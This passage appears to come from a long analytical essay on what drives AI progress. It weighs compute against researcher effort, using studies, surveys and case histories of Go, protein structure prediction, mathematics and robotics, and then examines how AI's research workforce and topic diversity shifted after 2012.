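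AI companies could collect better evidence fairly easily. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Algorithms that need more compute

Dividing progress between A and C makes sense only if the two are reasonably independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that they are not. Most of the researchers belong to MIT FutureTech, the group that considers hardware the binding constraint on AI. They took Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

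The researchers first ran ablation experiments, changing one part at a time, on a small Transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind today's large language models. For each improvement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance without it. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the improvements, including the switch from long short-term memory (LSTM) networks to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

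Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and networks that use only some of their parts at a time raises the total to about 76-fold, still almost 300 times less than 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for improvements that become more valuable as models grow. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and measured the loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text. Part of the loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) for a modern Transformer and C^(−0.067) for an LSTM, where C is compute. Halving the avoidable loss therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM, so each halving widens the Transformer's advantage about 18-fold. Reversing the main improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 hardly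 changed its exponent.

The other change that depends on scale is a switch between rules for spending compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any additional compute for larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this switch from published formulas rather than testing it in an experiment, and they assumed that developers had followed the earlier rule.

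The researchers extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling reduces it by a factor of 3.7. Together, all the improvements they considered reduce it by a factor of 3,360. Measured logarithmically, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the extrapolated gains. The researchers place these gains mainly between 2017 and 2023.

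The 88 per cent figure is much less certain than the experiments behind it, the largest of which used tens of thousands of times less compute than the models of 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the curves fixed to their measured values at small scale, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain. A larger worry is that the LSTMs may have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very few have done the same for LSTMs. The team tuned both designs in the same way and took most of its LSTM settings from earlier research, but it acknowledges that more tuning might narrow the gap. The study also doesn't test the effect of data, which some researchers consider the main source of algorithmic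 progress.

### What if compute drives algorithmic progress?

If Gundlach and colleagues are broadly right, much of what earlier studies measured as a steady stream of new ideas was a few ideas becoming more valuable as compute budgets grew. They estimate that at a fixed budget of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from hardware over ten years. Researchers with small compute budgets would therefore have gained far less from new algorithms than the leading companies did.

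The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers, all with the same improvement that doubles their efficiency. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

This makes the returns to research look smaller. If efficiency rose 3,360-fold over 11 years while effort grew 2.5-fold a year, the returns would be about 0.8. If we instead use the 20-fold gain at a fixed budget, they would be about 0.3. The growth rate for effort is based on recent company staffing and is probably too high for the early years, so neither number is a good estimate on its own. Still, the gap between them suggests how much of the apparent productivity of AI researchers may have depended on growing budgets. It also implies that slower growth in compute would slow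 algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large models, but suggest this may be because developers were building ever larger models and had no reason to look for other kinds of algorithms. If compute had stayed fixed, the same researchers might have searched for ways to make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories to some extent do. In that case, the experiments understate what research could have achieved without more compute. The record of what researchers actually invented cannot settle this.

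Research deserves some of the credit for these gains, along with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer in 2023 who knew only about LSTMs would have needed several hundred times as much compute to match a Transformer. The gains depended both on researchers inventing the Transformer and on funding for computers large enough to show how good it was. An idea that helps only in large models can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without large budgets may have dropped some good ideas.

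### What AI researchers believed in 2022

Another way to estimate the effect of research effort is to ask AI researchers. The best-known attempt is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The organisation contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 responded between June and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The organisation asked some of them to estimate how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been if one input to AI research had been scarcer.

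| Imagined change | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort over the past decade | 25% |
| Half as much funding over the past decade | 35% |
| Half as much effort on training datasets over the past decade | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms over the past decade | 50% |
| Hardware costs falling 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

We can convert the first two answers into elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is constant, progress is proportional to the input raised to the power of the elasticity. Halving researcher effort leaves 75 per cent of the progress, so 0.5^e = 0.75 and the elasticity e is about 0.4. Halving funding leaves 65 per cent, which gives about 0.6. Constant elasticity is a strong assumption, because a field that loses half its staff may cut its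 least promising projects first, so the next cut would do more damage.

The table also exaggerates the importance of hardware, because computing ends up four times as expensive in the hardware question, whereas the other questions only halve an input. Under the same assumption, the elasticity for hardware is about 0.7, which is still higher than for researchers, but the gap is smaller than the one between 60 and 25 per cent.

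The five answers add up to 220 per cent, which is possible because each describes what would be lost if one thing changed and everything else stayed the same. When inputs depend on each other, these losses overlap. Removing either wheel from a bicycle makes it impossible to ride, so adding the two losses would give 200 per cent of the bicycle's usefulness. The survey's categories also overlap, since funding pays for researchers, datasets and computers. The survey therefore doesn't show that researchers caused 25 per cent of AI progress.

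The survey also does not closely match the research equation. By that equation, if effort had grown 2.5-fold a year for ten years, halving it would have delayed algorithmic progress by nine months, a loss of about 8 per cent. The loss would be close to 25 per cent if effort had doubled only every two and a half years. Perhaps respondents remembered a decade in which the field grew more slowly than leading companies have since. They may also have guessed, since few people have experience estimating such things.

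A larger survey the following year gives some reason to suspect that respondents were guessing. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers, though not all of them received every question. Respondents again considered cheaper computing the most important input and researcher effort one of the least important. But they now ranked progress in algorithms as low as researcher effort, after it had tied for second place in 2022. Individual answers varied widely, and many were 0 or 100 per cent, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that some respondents had misunderstood the question. The surveys are reasonable evidence that researchers saw several inputs as important, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

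### Is talent or compute harder to get?

In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, about two thirds of them academics. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90 per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52 per cent gave large amounts of compute the same rating. If their budget doubled, 52 per cent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Forty-three per cent had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years.

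Yet when asked about the whole field, the same people ranked compute first. 59 per cent strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the past decade, while only 32 per cent strongly agreed that more researchers had. The two views are compatible if a small number of expensive projects produced much of the field's progress, because most researchers could then be short of colleagues even though the most important results depended on chips. As one would expect, the researchers who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough of it.

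Researchers at leading AI companies gave a different answer, though to a much more extreme question. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of these companies. They were asked to imagine that 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee while compute kept growing at its usual rate. This would increase the company's intellectual labour 900-fold. Most of the five thought the time needed to run experiments would become the main constraint. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster.

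If we again assume a constant elasticity, these guesses imply a value between about 0.1 and 0.44. The upper end is close to the 0.4 from the AI Impacts survey. The lower end would mean that extra labour achieves very little without extra compute. We can't tell which end is closer to the truth from five people in the interviewers' own professional networks, a sample Forethought describes as small and biased. The elasticity would probably also fall as labour became more abundant, so we shouldn't use this range to predict what would happen if a company merely doubled its staff.

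The interviewees' reasons are more useful than their numbers. One said that experiments were already waiting in a queue for chips, so more people would just make the queue longer. Small experiments were usually limited by the time it took to write the code. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, also used little compute and was limited more by a shortage of talent. Several interviewees thought that better planning could extract more information from the same chips, but they disagreed about how much. Another problem was that some methods fail in small models but work in large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues' results would suggest.

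The CSET survey and the Forethought interviews are largely compatible. Most of the CSET respondents worked at universities, and the survey asked what they would do with twice the money. The Forethought interviewees worked on some of the largest models and were asked to imagine having 900 times the labour. If people and compute complement each other, whichever is scarcer will seem more important. For most AI researchers in 2022, the scarcer input was probably talent. For the companies that build the largest models, it is more likely to be compute, especially when they add staff faster than chips.

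### What the totals leave out

All these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, as growth models usually do. Moving researchers from images to language leaves R unchanged, so the research equation predicts no change in A. Similarly, the survey question about halving the number of researchers didn't specify which researchers would leave.

A also hides the differences between capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues' explanation for the Gundlach results is that researchers put their effort into looking for methods that suited large models, and found them. The same R, aimed at small models, might have produced a similar number of discoveries but quite different AI systems.

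Some of these differences show up where Ho and colleagues' single capability scale fits badly. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two companies optimised their models for different purposes. It could also reflect differences in data or design, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the models' overall scores.

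## Do capabilities arrive sooner when laboratories turn to them?

Histories of individual capabilities can sometimes show whether it matters which problems researchers work on; growth accounting can't. Leading AI laboratories took up Go, protein structure prediction, mathematics and robotics at fairly clear dates, and in each case somebody had measured performance beforehand.

### What a good test needs

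A natural experiment on this question should use a change in effort that has a known date and was not prompted by success already being near. Such changes are rare, because laboratories usually expand work that is already going well.

The test must also use the same measure of performance before and after, and account for differences in compute. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) describes this problem in scoring his own predictions about Atari video games. The best median score across the games in 2016 was about 150 per cent of a professional tester's. A new system reached 434 per cent in 2017, nearly triple the 2016 score, but it used far more compute. The best system with roughly the old amount of compute scored 223 per cent, an increase of about half.

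Finally, we need a comparison field that had the same compute and general methods but did not get the extra attention. If that field improved just as quickly, attention probably wasn't the cause.

Several other things can produce a sudden improvement. A computer may be able to check answers, so that a system can learn from its own attempts. Data may be plentiful, or trial and error may require few resources. A general model may also have improved at a task nobody had targeted.

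These features also attract laboratories, which biases any list of successes. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi observed that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind prefers well-defined problems with clear scores and a lot of data. Such problems may have been close to being solved anyway.

### Go

The first program to play the board game Go dates from 1968, and programs reached beginner level some time before 1987, according to Grace (2020) in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. They took another 30 years to surpass the best humans. The early dates are rough because the first programs seldom played in tournaments and so had no ratings.

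According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Go programs with hand-written rules reached a medium amateur level, and Monte Carlo tree search took programs to a strong amateur level from the mid-2000s. This method plays out a position many times with quick, partly random moves, and favors the moves that most often led to a win. According to *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), progress had come mainly from refinements of tree search, and the best programs were still weaker than professionals.

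DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to the search. One suggested promising moves and the other estimated who was winning, so the search could skip most moves and didn't have to play every simulated game to the end. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games, although Fan won two of five informal ones. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017.

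The increase in effort was large for such a small field. In a 2016 post on AlphaGo, Brundage put DeepMind's team at 15 to 20 people, whereas Facebook's rival project had one or two. DeepMind also used far more hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 280 graphics chips and 1,920 ordinary processors, while Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, used no graphics chips.

Much of AlphaGo's lead came from this hardware. DeepMind tested the same basic algorithm on machines of different sizes and rated each version on the Elo scale. The ratings ran from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, and a version 800 points ahead of another should win 99 games in 100. On a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly better than its predecessors.

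Some of this still counts as an effect of attention, though. The chips existed regardless, and DeepMind chose to use them for Go, which a small team with no budget could not have done. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* describes a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2017, and the largest of those runs trained a Go program.

The timing is a bigger problem for the test, because neural networks already looked likely to succeed at Go when DeepMind formed its large team. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), which came partly from DeepMind, notes that even a small network had predicted 34.6 per cent of experts' moves in 2008, about as many as Crazy Stone's large database of patterns. Deep networks had since transformed computer vision, so trying them on Go was an obvious next step, and a group at the University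 of Edinburgh published the same idea in the same month as that paper.

The rival programs are the most useful comparison, because they could use the same methods without a large team. Facebook's program gained two to three amateur ranks within a few months of adopting neural networks, and an experimental version of the Japanese program Zen briefly did even better. Chess is a weaker comparison. The leading chess programs didn't yet use neural networks in 2015, so we can't use chess to separate the effect of DeepMind's attention from that of the new method. Still, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, so faster hardware alone didn't cause sudden leaps in every board game.

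DeepMind probably brought superhuman Go forward by only a few years. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another decade, but small teams were already improving quickly with neural networks. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend of earlier programs and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was slightly too early. Progress slowed after his forecast, so an update in 2014 would have given a later date.

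Progress on Go was also unusually easy to speed up, because the rules determine who won and a program can produce its own data by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without human games, played nearly five million games in about three days.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, researchers have tested methods for predicting shapes in a contest called CASP, held every two years. The organisers hand out the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and independent assessors compare the predicted shapes with those found by experiment.

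The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. A random guess gets 20 to 30, a score above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right, and a score above 75 means that many details are right too (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

Unlike Go, protein structure prediction already had many researchers. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, estimated that dozens of academic groups, with researchers in the low hundreds, were working on the problem. Yet accuracy on the hardest targets had hardly changed for about ten years before 2012, which counts against any simple link between the number of researchers and progress.

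Protein structure prediction was improving before DeepMind entered the field. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so a program can infer contacts by comparing related proteins from many species. For years, only about 20 per cent of programs' most confident contact predictions were correct. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, better statistical methods raised this to 47 per cent in 2016. Deep learning raised it to 70 per cent in 2018, and several groups achieved similar results.

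DeepMind entered the contest for the first time in 2018, with about ten people, and won. Its program, AlphaFold, predicted a range of likely distances between each pair of amino acids and then adjusted the chain to fit them. AlQuraishi calculated that the best score improved about 1.8 times as much as it had in recent contests. The runner-up's score improved by almost exactly the usual amount, so most of the extra improvement came from AlphaFold. He also thought that two academic groups, led by Jinbo Xu and Yang Zhang, together knew enough to build something comparable. But the groups were competitors and kept their methods secret until each contest ended, so nobody combined those methods.

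If DeepMind had stopped after its first system, it would have saved the field about two years. But its second, AlphaFold2, reached a median score of 92.4 in 2020. Other teams also had deep learning by then. Around half mentioned it in their summaries, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, and Microsoft and Tencent had entered. On moderately difficult proteins, the best of these teams typically scored 75, while AlphaFold2 scored around 90.

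This is the best comparison in the four cases, because the other teams worked on the same proteins with the same public data, and some had a technology company's resources. If plentiful data and general progress in deep learning had been enough, the gap should have been small. The comparison may even understate DeepMind's contribution. The company had explained its first system in enough detail for other groups to reproduce it, so some of their progress came from DeepMind's work.

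AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s, so AlphaFold2 arrived seven to nine years ahead of his forecast. He was probably too cautious, since the runner-up in 2020 had already reached roughly the accuracy he expected for 2022. Three to seven years seems a more reasonable estimate of the time saved.

It's less clear that DeepMind's contribution should be called "attention". Its team was tiny compared with the academic field, so it would barely have changed the number of researchers. AlQuraishi mainly credits the particular people, and then how they worked. They were experienced, had few administrative duties and shared results with one another constantly, and 18 of them shared first authorship of the summary of their method. University groups, by contrast, lose their students every few years and reward individual achievement. A funder who added twenty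 researchers across ten competing laboratories might therefore have changed very little.

AlphaFold2 also depended on much earlier research attention. It learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades determining and adding to a public database, partly through large government-funded programmes set up for this purpose. Plentiful data is a rival explanation for DeepMind's success, but the data existed because people had decided to collect it.

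Such data is scarce for RNA, whose molecules also fold into shapes. CASP added RNA in 2022, in the hope that the new methods would carry over. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that deep learning was still no better than older methods in the 2024 contest, and that both did badly unless a similar structure was already known. They think the main reason is that far fewer RNA structures are available for training. A public competition then drew more than 1,700 teams, but its best entries only matched the winners of the 2024 contest, and the top strategy searched for similar known structures without using deep learning. This surge in attention brought little immediate progress, though most of the teams probably worked on RNA for only a few months.

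Predictions for groups of proteins that bind together became much more accurate between 2020 and 2022, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the jump directly to AlphaFold's methods. Once DeepMind had published its system, others could improve on it. In 2024 the best academic group did slightly better than the newer AlphaFold3. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin won several categories in 2026 by running several prediction programs side by side and selecting the best result. DeepMind's attention seems to have mattered most before publication. More attention to single proteins can now improve predictions only a little, because they are often about as accurate as the experiments.

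### Mathematics

Mathematics offers something close to a controlled experiment. In 2021 Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school competitions in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The best language model they tested solved 6.9 per cent. The next year, researchers at Google trained PaLM, a finished general model, further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, which added only about 3 per cent to the amount of text it had processed.

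Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) reported in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* that the score rose from 8.8 to 33.6 per cent. It reached 50.3 per cent when the model, now called Minerva, answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. The models that scored 8.8 and 33.6 per cent had the same design and size and nearly the same training compute, so almost all of the difference must come from the decision to train on mathematics.

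About nine months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model that scored 42.5 per cent with one answer per problem, according to Bubeck and colleagues' *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). By that measure, Google's special effort brought this level of performance forward by less than a year. However, GPT-4 isn't a pure case of spillover, because OpenAI had included practice problems from the same benchmark in its training data.

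Something similar happened with the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. DeepMind built a specialised system, AlphaProof, that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team used a language model to translate problems into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove them, and training reinforced the choices that led to proofs Lean accepted. In 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, but they needed up to three days for some problems.

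In 2025 DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold, using general language models that wrote ordinary prose and kept to the students' time limit. OpenAI's core team for the project had three people. The earlier specialised system had been ahead of general models for about a year.

By late 2026 AI systems were settling research questions that had been open for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture. They show that one particular formula can't be computed efficiently using only addition and multiplication. Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs on the same day in November, both with Lean versions. The Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in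 the same month. In December DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a team of AI agents found the proof using an internal version of the general model Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

When two companies solve the same old problem at about the same time, the most likely reason is something they share. Both had strong general models and could use Lean. One company's decision to concentrate on mathematics would not explain the coincidence. But both companies may have increased their work on mathematics at the same time, so the coincidence doesn't show that attention was unimportant across the industry. Somebody also had to choose the problems, run the agents and pay for the compute.

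Automatic checking is the strongest rival explanation. A checker lets a model learn from millions of attempts without a human marking them, and it makes the final proof trustworthy. It also helps to explain why companies chose mathematics, so the change in effort did not have a cause unrelated to how easy progress would be, as the test requires. Yet Lean would have been much less useful without mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers began in 2017, when few AI companies cared about the subject. As with protein structures, earlier attention created the conditions that made later progress look easy.

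There is good evidence that concentrating on mathematics produces particular results sooner, but the lead over general models was about a year or less in the two cases where we can measure it. The 2026 proofs are too recent for a similar comparison.

### Robotics

Robotics is the only one of the four fields that a leading laboratory abandoned. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube (Akkaya et al., *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). The control program trained in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. On the real hand, it solved the cube from the hardest scrambles in only a fifth of attempts.

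In 2021 OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that the company had closed its robotics team. He explained that AI could make enormous progress wherever data was available, and that robotics didn't have enough. OpenAI moved the researchers to other projects, and Zaremba went on to lead work on models that write code.

OpenAI's departure from robotics is a weak test of whether attention speeds up progress, even though it has a clear date. OpenAI left because it expected slow progress, so slow progress afterwards would not show that its departure was the cause. One company is also a small part of robotics, and Google's robots improved as it continued its own work.

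OpenAI's closure of its robotics team is better evidence about the order in which capabilities arrive. OpenAI released a strong code-writing model in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2022. It might have released them somewhat later if it had kept the team, but we can't say how much later. Robotics was a modest part of the company, and language models were already improving quickly with scale.

Google's *RT-1* (2022) shows why data was such an obstacle. Brohan and colleagues collected about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months, or around 20 per robot per day. AlphaGo Zero played more than 130,000 games every two hours. A robot also has to act in real time, somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt, and mistakes can damage the equipment.

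Part of the solution came from general models. For *RT-2* (2023), Brohan and colleagues took a model that had learned from text and images on the web and trained it to output robot movements as if they were words. The robots succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts involving objects, backgrounds and surroundings that were not in the robot data, compared with 32 per cent for RT-1. A version trained only on robot data did very badly. This is a particularly clear case of spillover, because nobody had put those pictures and captions online to help robots.

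Investors then funded robotics companies. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, raised $675 million in February 2024, and Physical Intelligence, which develops general control models for robots, raised $400 million that November. OpenAI invested in both companies and began hiring for robotics again. It seems fairly clear that progress was at least as much a cause of this investment as a result of it, because investors could see what language models had achieved, and RT-2 suggested that robots could benefit too.

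The boom may still have sped up progress. In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. Almost 98 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other kinds of robots and the web. The company still had to collect the remaining examples in real homes, which takes staff and money. If data is the main constraint, attention can help by attracting funding to pay people to gather it. But that is slower than generating games of Go, and we can't tell from the results of the boom's first two years how much sooner household robots will arrive because of it.

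Robotics is also a rough comparison for mathematics. The same companies had the same chips and similar general models for both, but mathematics advanced much further between 2021 and 2026. Part of the difference is attention, since OpenAI had left robotics but kept working on mathematics. A larger part is probably that Lean can check millions of proofs overnight, while robotics has no comparable way to check physical tasks such as washing dishes.

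### How long does a special effort stay ahead?

If general models will eventually learn a task anyway through spillover, a dedicated team gains only the time between its own success and theirs. That gap was about nine months for school mathematics and about a year for the Olympiad.

The gap has been much longer for protein structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether general coding agents could predict structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they had access to databases of sequences and known structures. Without the databases, their accuracy fell sharply and they were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. So six years after AlphaFold2, general systems can do part of the job with the help of databases. Some of this ability may also come from AlphaFold itself, since the scientific literature they learned from discusses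 its methods at length.

A dedicated effort therefore seems to bring more lasting gains when the task depends on specialised data or methods that general models don't get from ordinary text. Go may be another such task, although DeepMind's programs had already surpassed the best human players by 2017. The gap may be shrinking as general models improve, but three examples from different fields are too few to establish a trend.

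None of the four cases meets all the requirements for a good test, and three began as projects that companies expected to succeed. The table's estimates of time saved are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

| Case | Change in effort | Change in performance | Strongest rival explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | From teams of a few people to 15–20 at DeepMind, with up to 280 graphics chips | Strong amateur in 2014; better than the best humans by 2017 | Cheap trial and error through self-play, with neural networks already showing promise | Attention probably saved a few years |
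| Protein structures | About ten people at DeepMind joined a field of perhaps a few hundred | Median score of 92.4 in 2020; on moderately hard proteins, about 90 against 75 for the best rivals | Decades of public data, and progress that began before DeepMind entered | Strongest case: perhaps three to seven years, but due to a particular team more than to headcount |
| Mathematics | Special training from 2022, then dedicated projects at several companies | 6.9% on school competition problems in 2021; Olympiad gold in 2025; proofs of long-open conjectures in 2026 | Automatic checking, together with better general models | A clear effect, but a lead of only about a year where it can be measured |
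| Robotics | OpenAI left by 2021; investors put in hundreds of millions of dollars from 2024 | Success in unfamiliar settings rose from 32% to 62% between RT-1 and RT-2; cleaning in unfamiliar homes in 2025 | Spillover from general models, with scarce robot data limiting progress | Little sign that OpenAI's exit delayed the field; too early to judge the boom |

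## Where have researchers gone since 2012, and has the field narrowed?

Since AlexNet's success in 2012, AI's workforce has changed mainly because researchers have left universities for companies and other computer scientists have moved into AI. A larger, better-funded field should improve its favourite methods faster. But it could also leave almost nobody working on alternatives, and neural networks were one such alternative before 2012.

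### From universities to companies

Technology companies recruited many researchers and graduates from leading universities in the 2010s, but it is hard to say how many. In 2021 Jurowetzki and colleagues traced researchers' careers through their publications, and later papers interpret a figure of 25 per cent from that study differently. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) report in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* that a quarter of the AI researchers at five elite institutions moved to industry. Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, seem to mean instead that a quarter of the researchers who moved came from those five institutions. The first interpretation would mean a severe loss for the five institutions, while the second would mostly show that companies prefer to hire from famous universities.

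*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) examined the institutions named on AI papers, drawn from 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv by August 2020. Companies made up about 10 per cent of these institutions, ten times their share in other subjects, and their share in AI had almost doubled in a decade. The 15 most active companies took part in around a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, but in just under a fifth in early 2020. They were publishing no less than before, but everyone else's output had grown faster.

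Company funding followed a similar path. Gnewuch and Ruas searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then slipped to 9 per cent in 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors sometimes forget to name their funders and companies publish some important work, such as Meta's report on its LLaMA language model, outside conferences.

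By these counts, most published AI research still comes from outside companies. But the counts are a poor guide to recent years, when staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.3-fold a year. A professor who leaves a university to do secret work at a company laboratory stops publishing, and so drops out of the counts. A falling company share of papers could therefore mean companies are doing less of the research, or that they are doing more of it and publishing less.

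### Into AI from the rest of computer science

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of researchers' moves. The team used 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and followed the 3.7 million authors who had written at least two of them. They sorted the papers into AI, theory and "systems", which covers subjects such as networks, databases and security. They labelled each author every year by the field in which the author had published most that year, and counted a change of label as a move. Of the 918,862 moves, 53.8 per cent were into AI.

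That percentage is less striking because there were only three possible destinations, and AI already accounted for 40 per cent of the papers in 2017 and more than 55 per cent in 2025. It does show that AI gained people overall, because the other 46.2 per cent of moves include every departure from AI. Arrivals exceeded departures by at least 7.6 per cent of all moves, or about 70,000. That minimum is quite small when spread over 35 years and millions of authors.

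Lu and colleagues also found that AI gained more people than it lost in every year they studied, including the 1990s, when conference attendance and press coverage were falling. So the movement into AI began long before the Transformer. Their very broad definition of AI may partly explain this result. It includes fuzzy logic, QR codes and some kinds of image encryption, so a security researcher who works on image encryption for a year can count as having moved into AI.

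Their description of who moves into AI is doubtful. They conclude that the typical mover is a fairly successful mid-career researcher, because the probability of moving peaks at age 31.8 and at the 82nd percentile of previous output. But they define age here as the number of years since a researcher's first paper. Someone 32 years past a first paper is probably in their mid-fifties and past mid-career. Either they have described the variable wrongly or the peak comes much later in life than they say.

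A large movement of researchers into AI would not by itself narrow the field, because newcomers such as database specialists may bring new problems and methods. We have to measure the variety of research to know whether it has fallen.

### Did AI research stop broadening?

Klinger and colleagues measured variety with a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to appear in the same abstracts. One group might contain "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare", for example. The model found 750 topics, and the researchers discarded 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret. They then described each paper as a mixture of the remaining topics and calculated three measures of diversity:

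- Balance is how evenly papers are spread across the topics.
- Weitzman diversity is how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each has.
- Rao–Stirling diversity combines the two. It is roughly the average distance between two papers picked at random.

Suppose a field has only two topics, language models and robot hands, and the distance between them is 1. If half the papers are on each, Rao–Stirling diversity is 0.5, because two random papers have different topics half the time. If 90 per cent are on language models, Rao–Stirling diversity falls to 0.18. Weitzman diversity is the same in both cases because both topics still exist.

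Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly levelled off earlier. The pattern was generally the same with other topic models and with samples of exactly 1,000 papers from each year, which kept the field's rapid growth from distorting the trend. Some versions showed a decline at the end.

Deep learning therefore seems to have made AI research more varied for about five years, as people tried it on one problem after another. The evidence suggests that the field then stopped broadening, rather than that it narrowed. This evidence ends in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. A topic can also lose share while the number of papers on it grows, as happened to the rivals to deep learning in Koch and Peterson's data.

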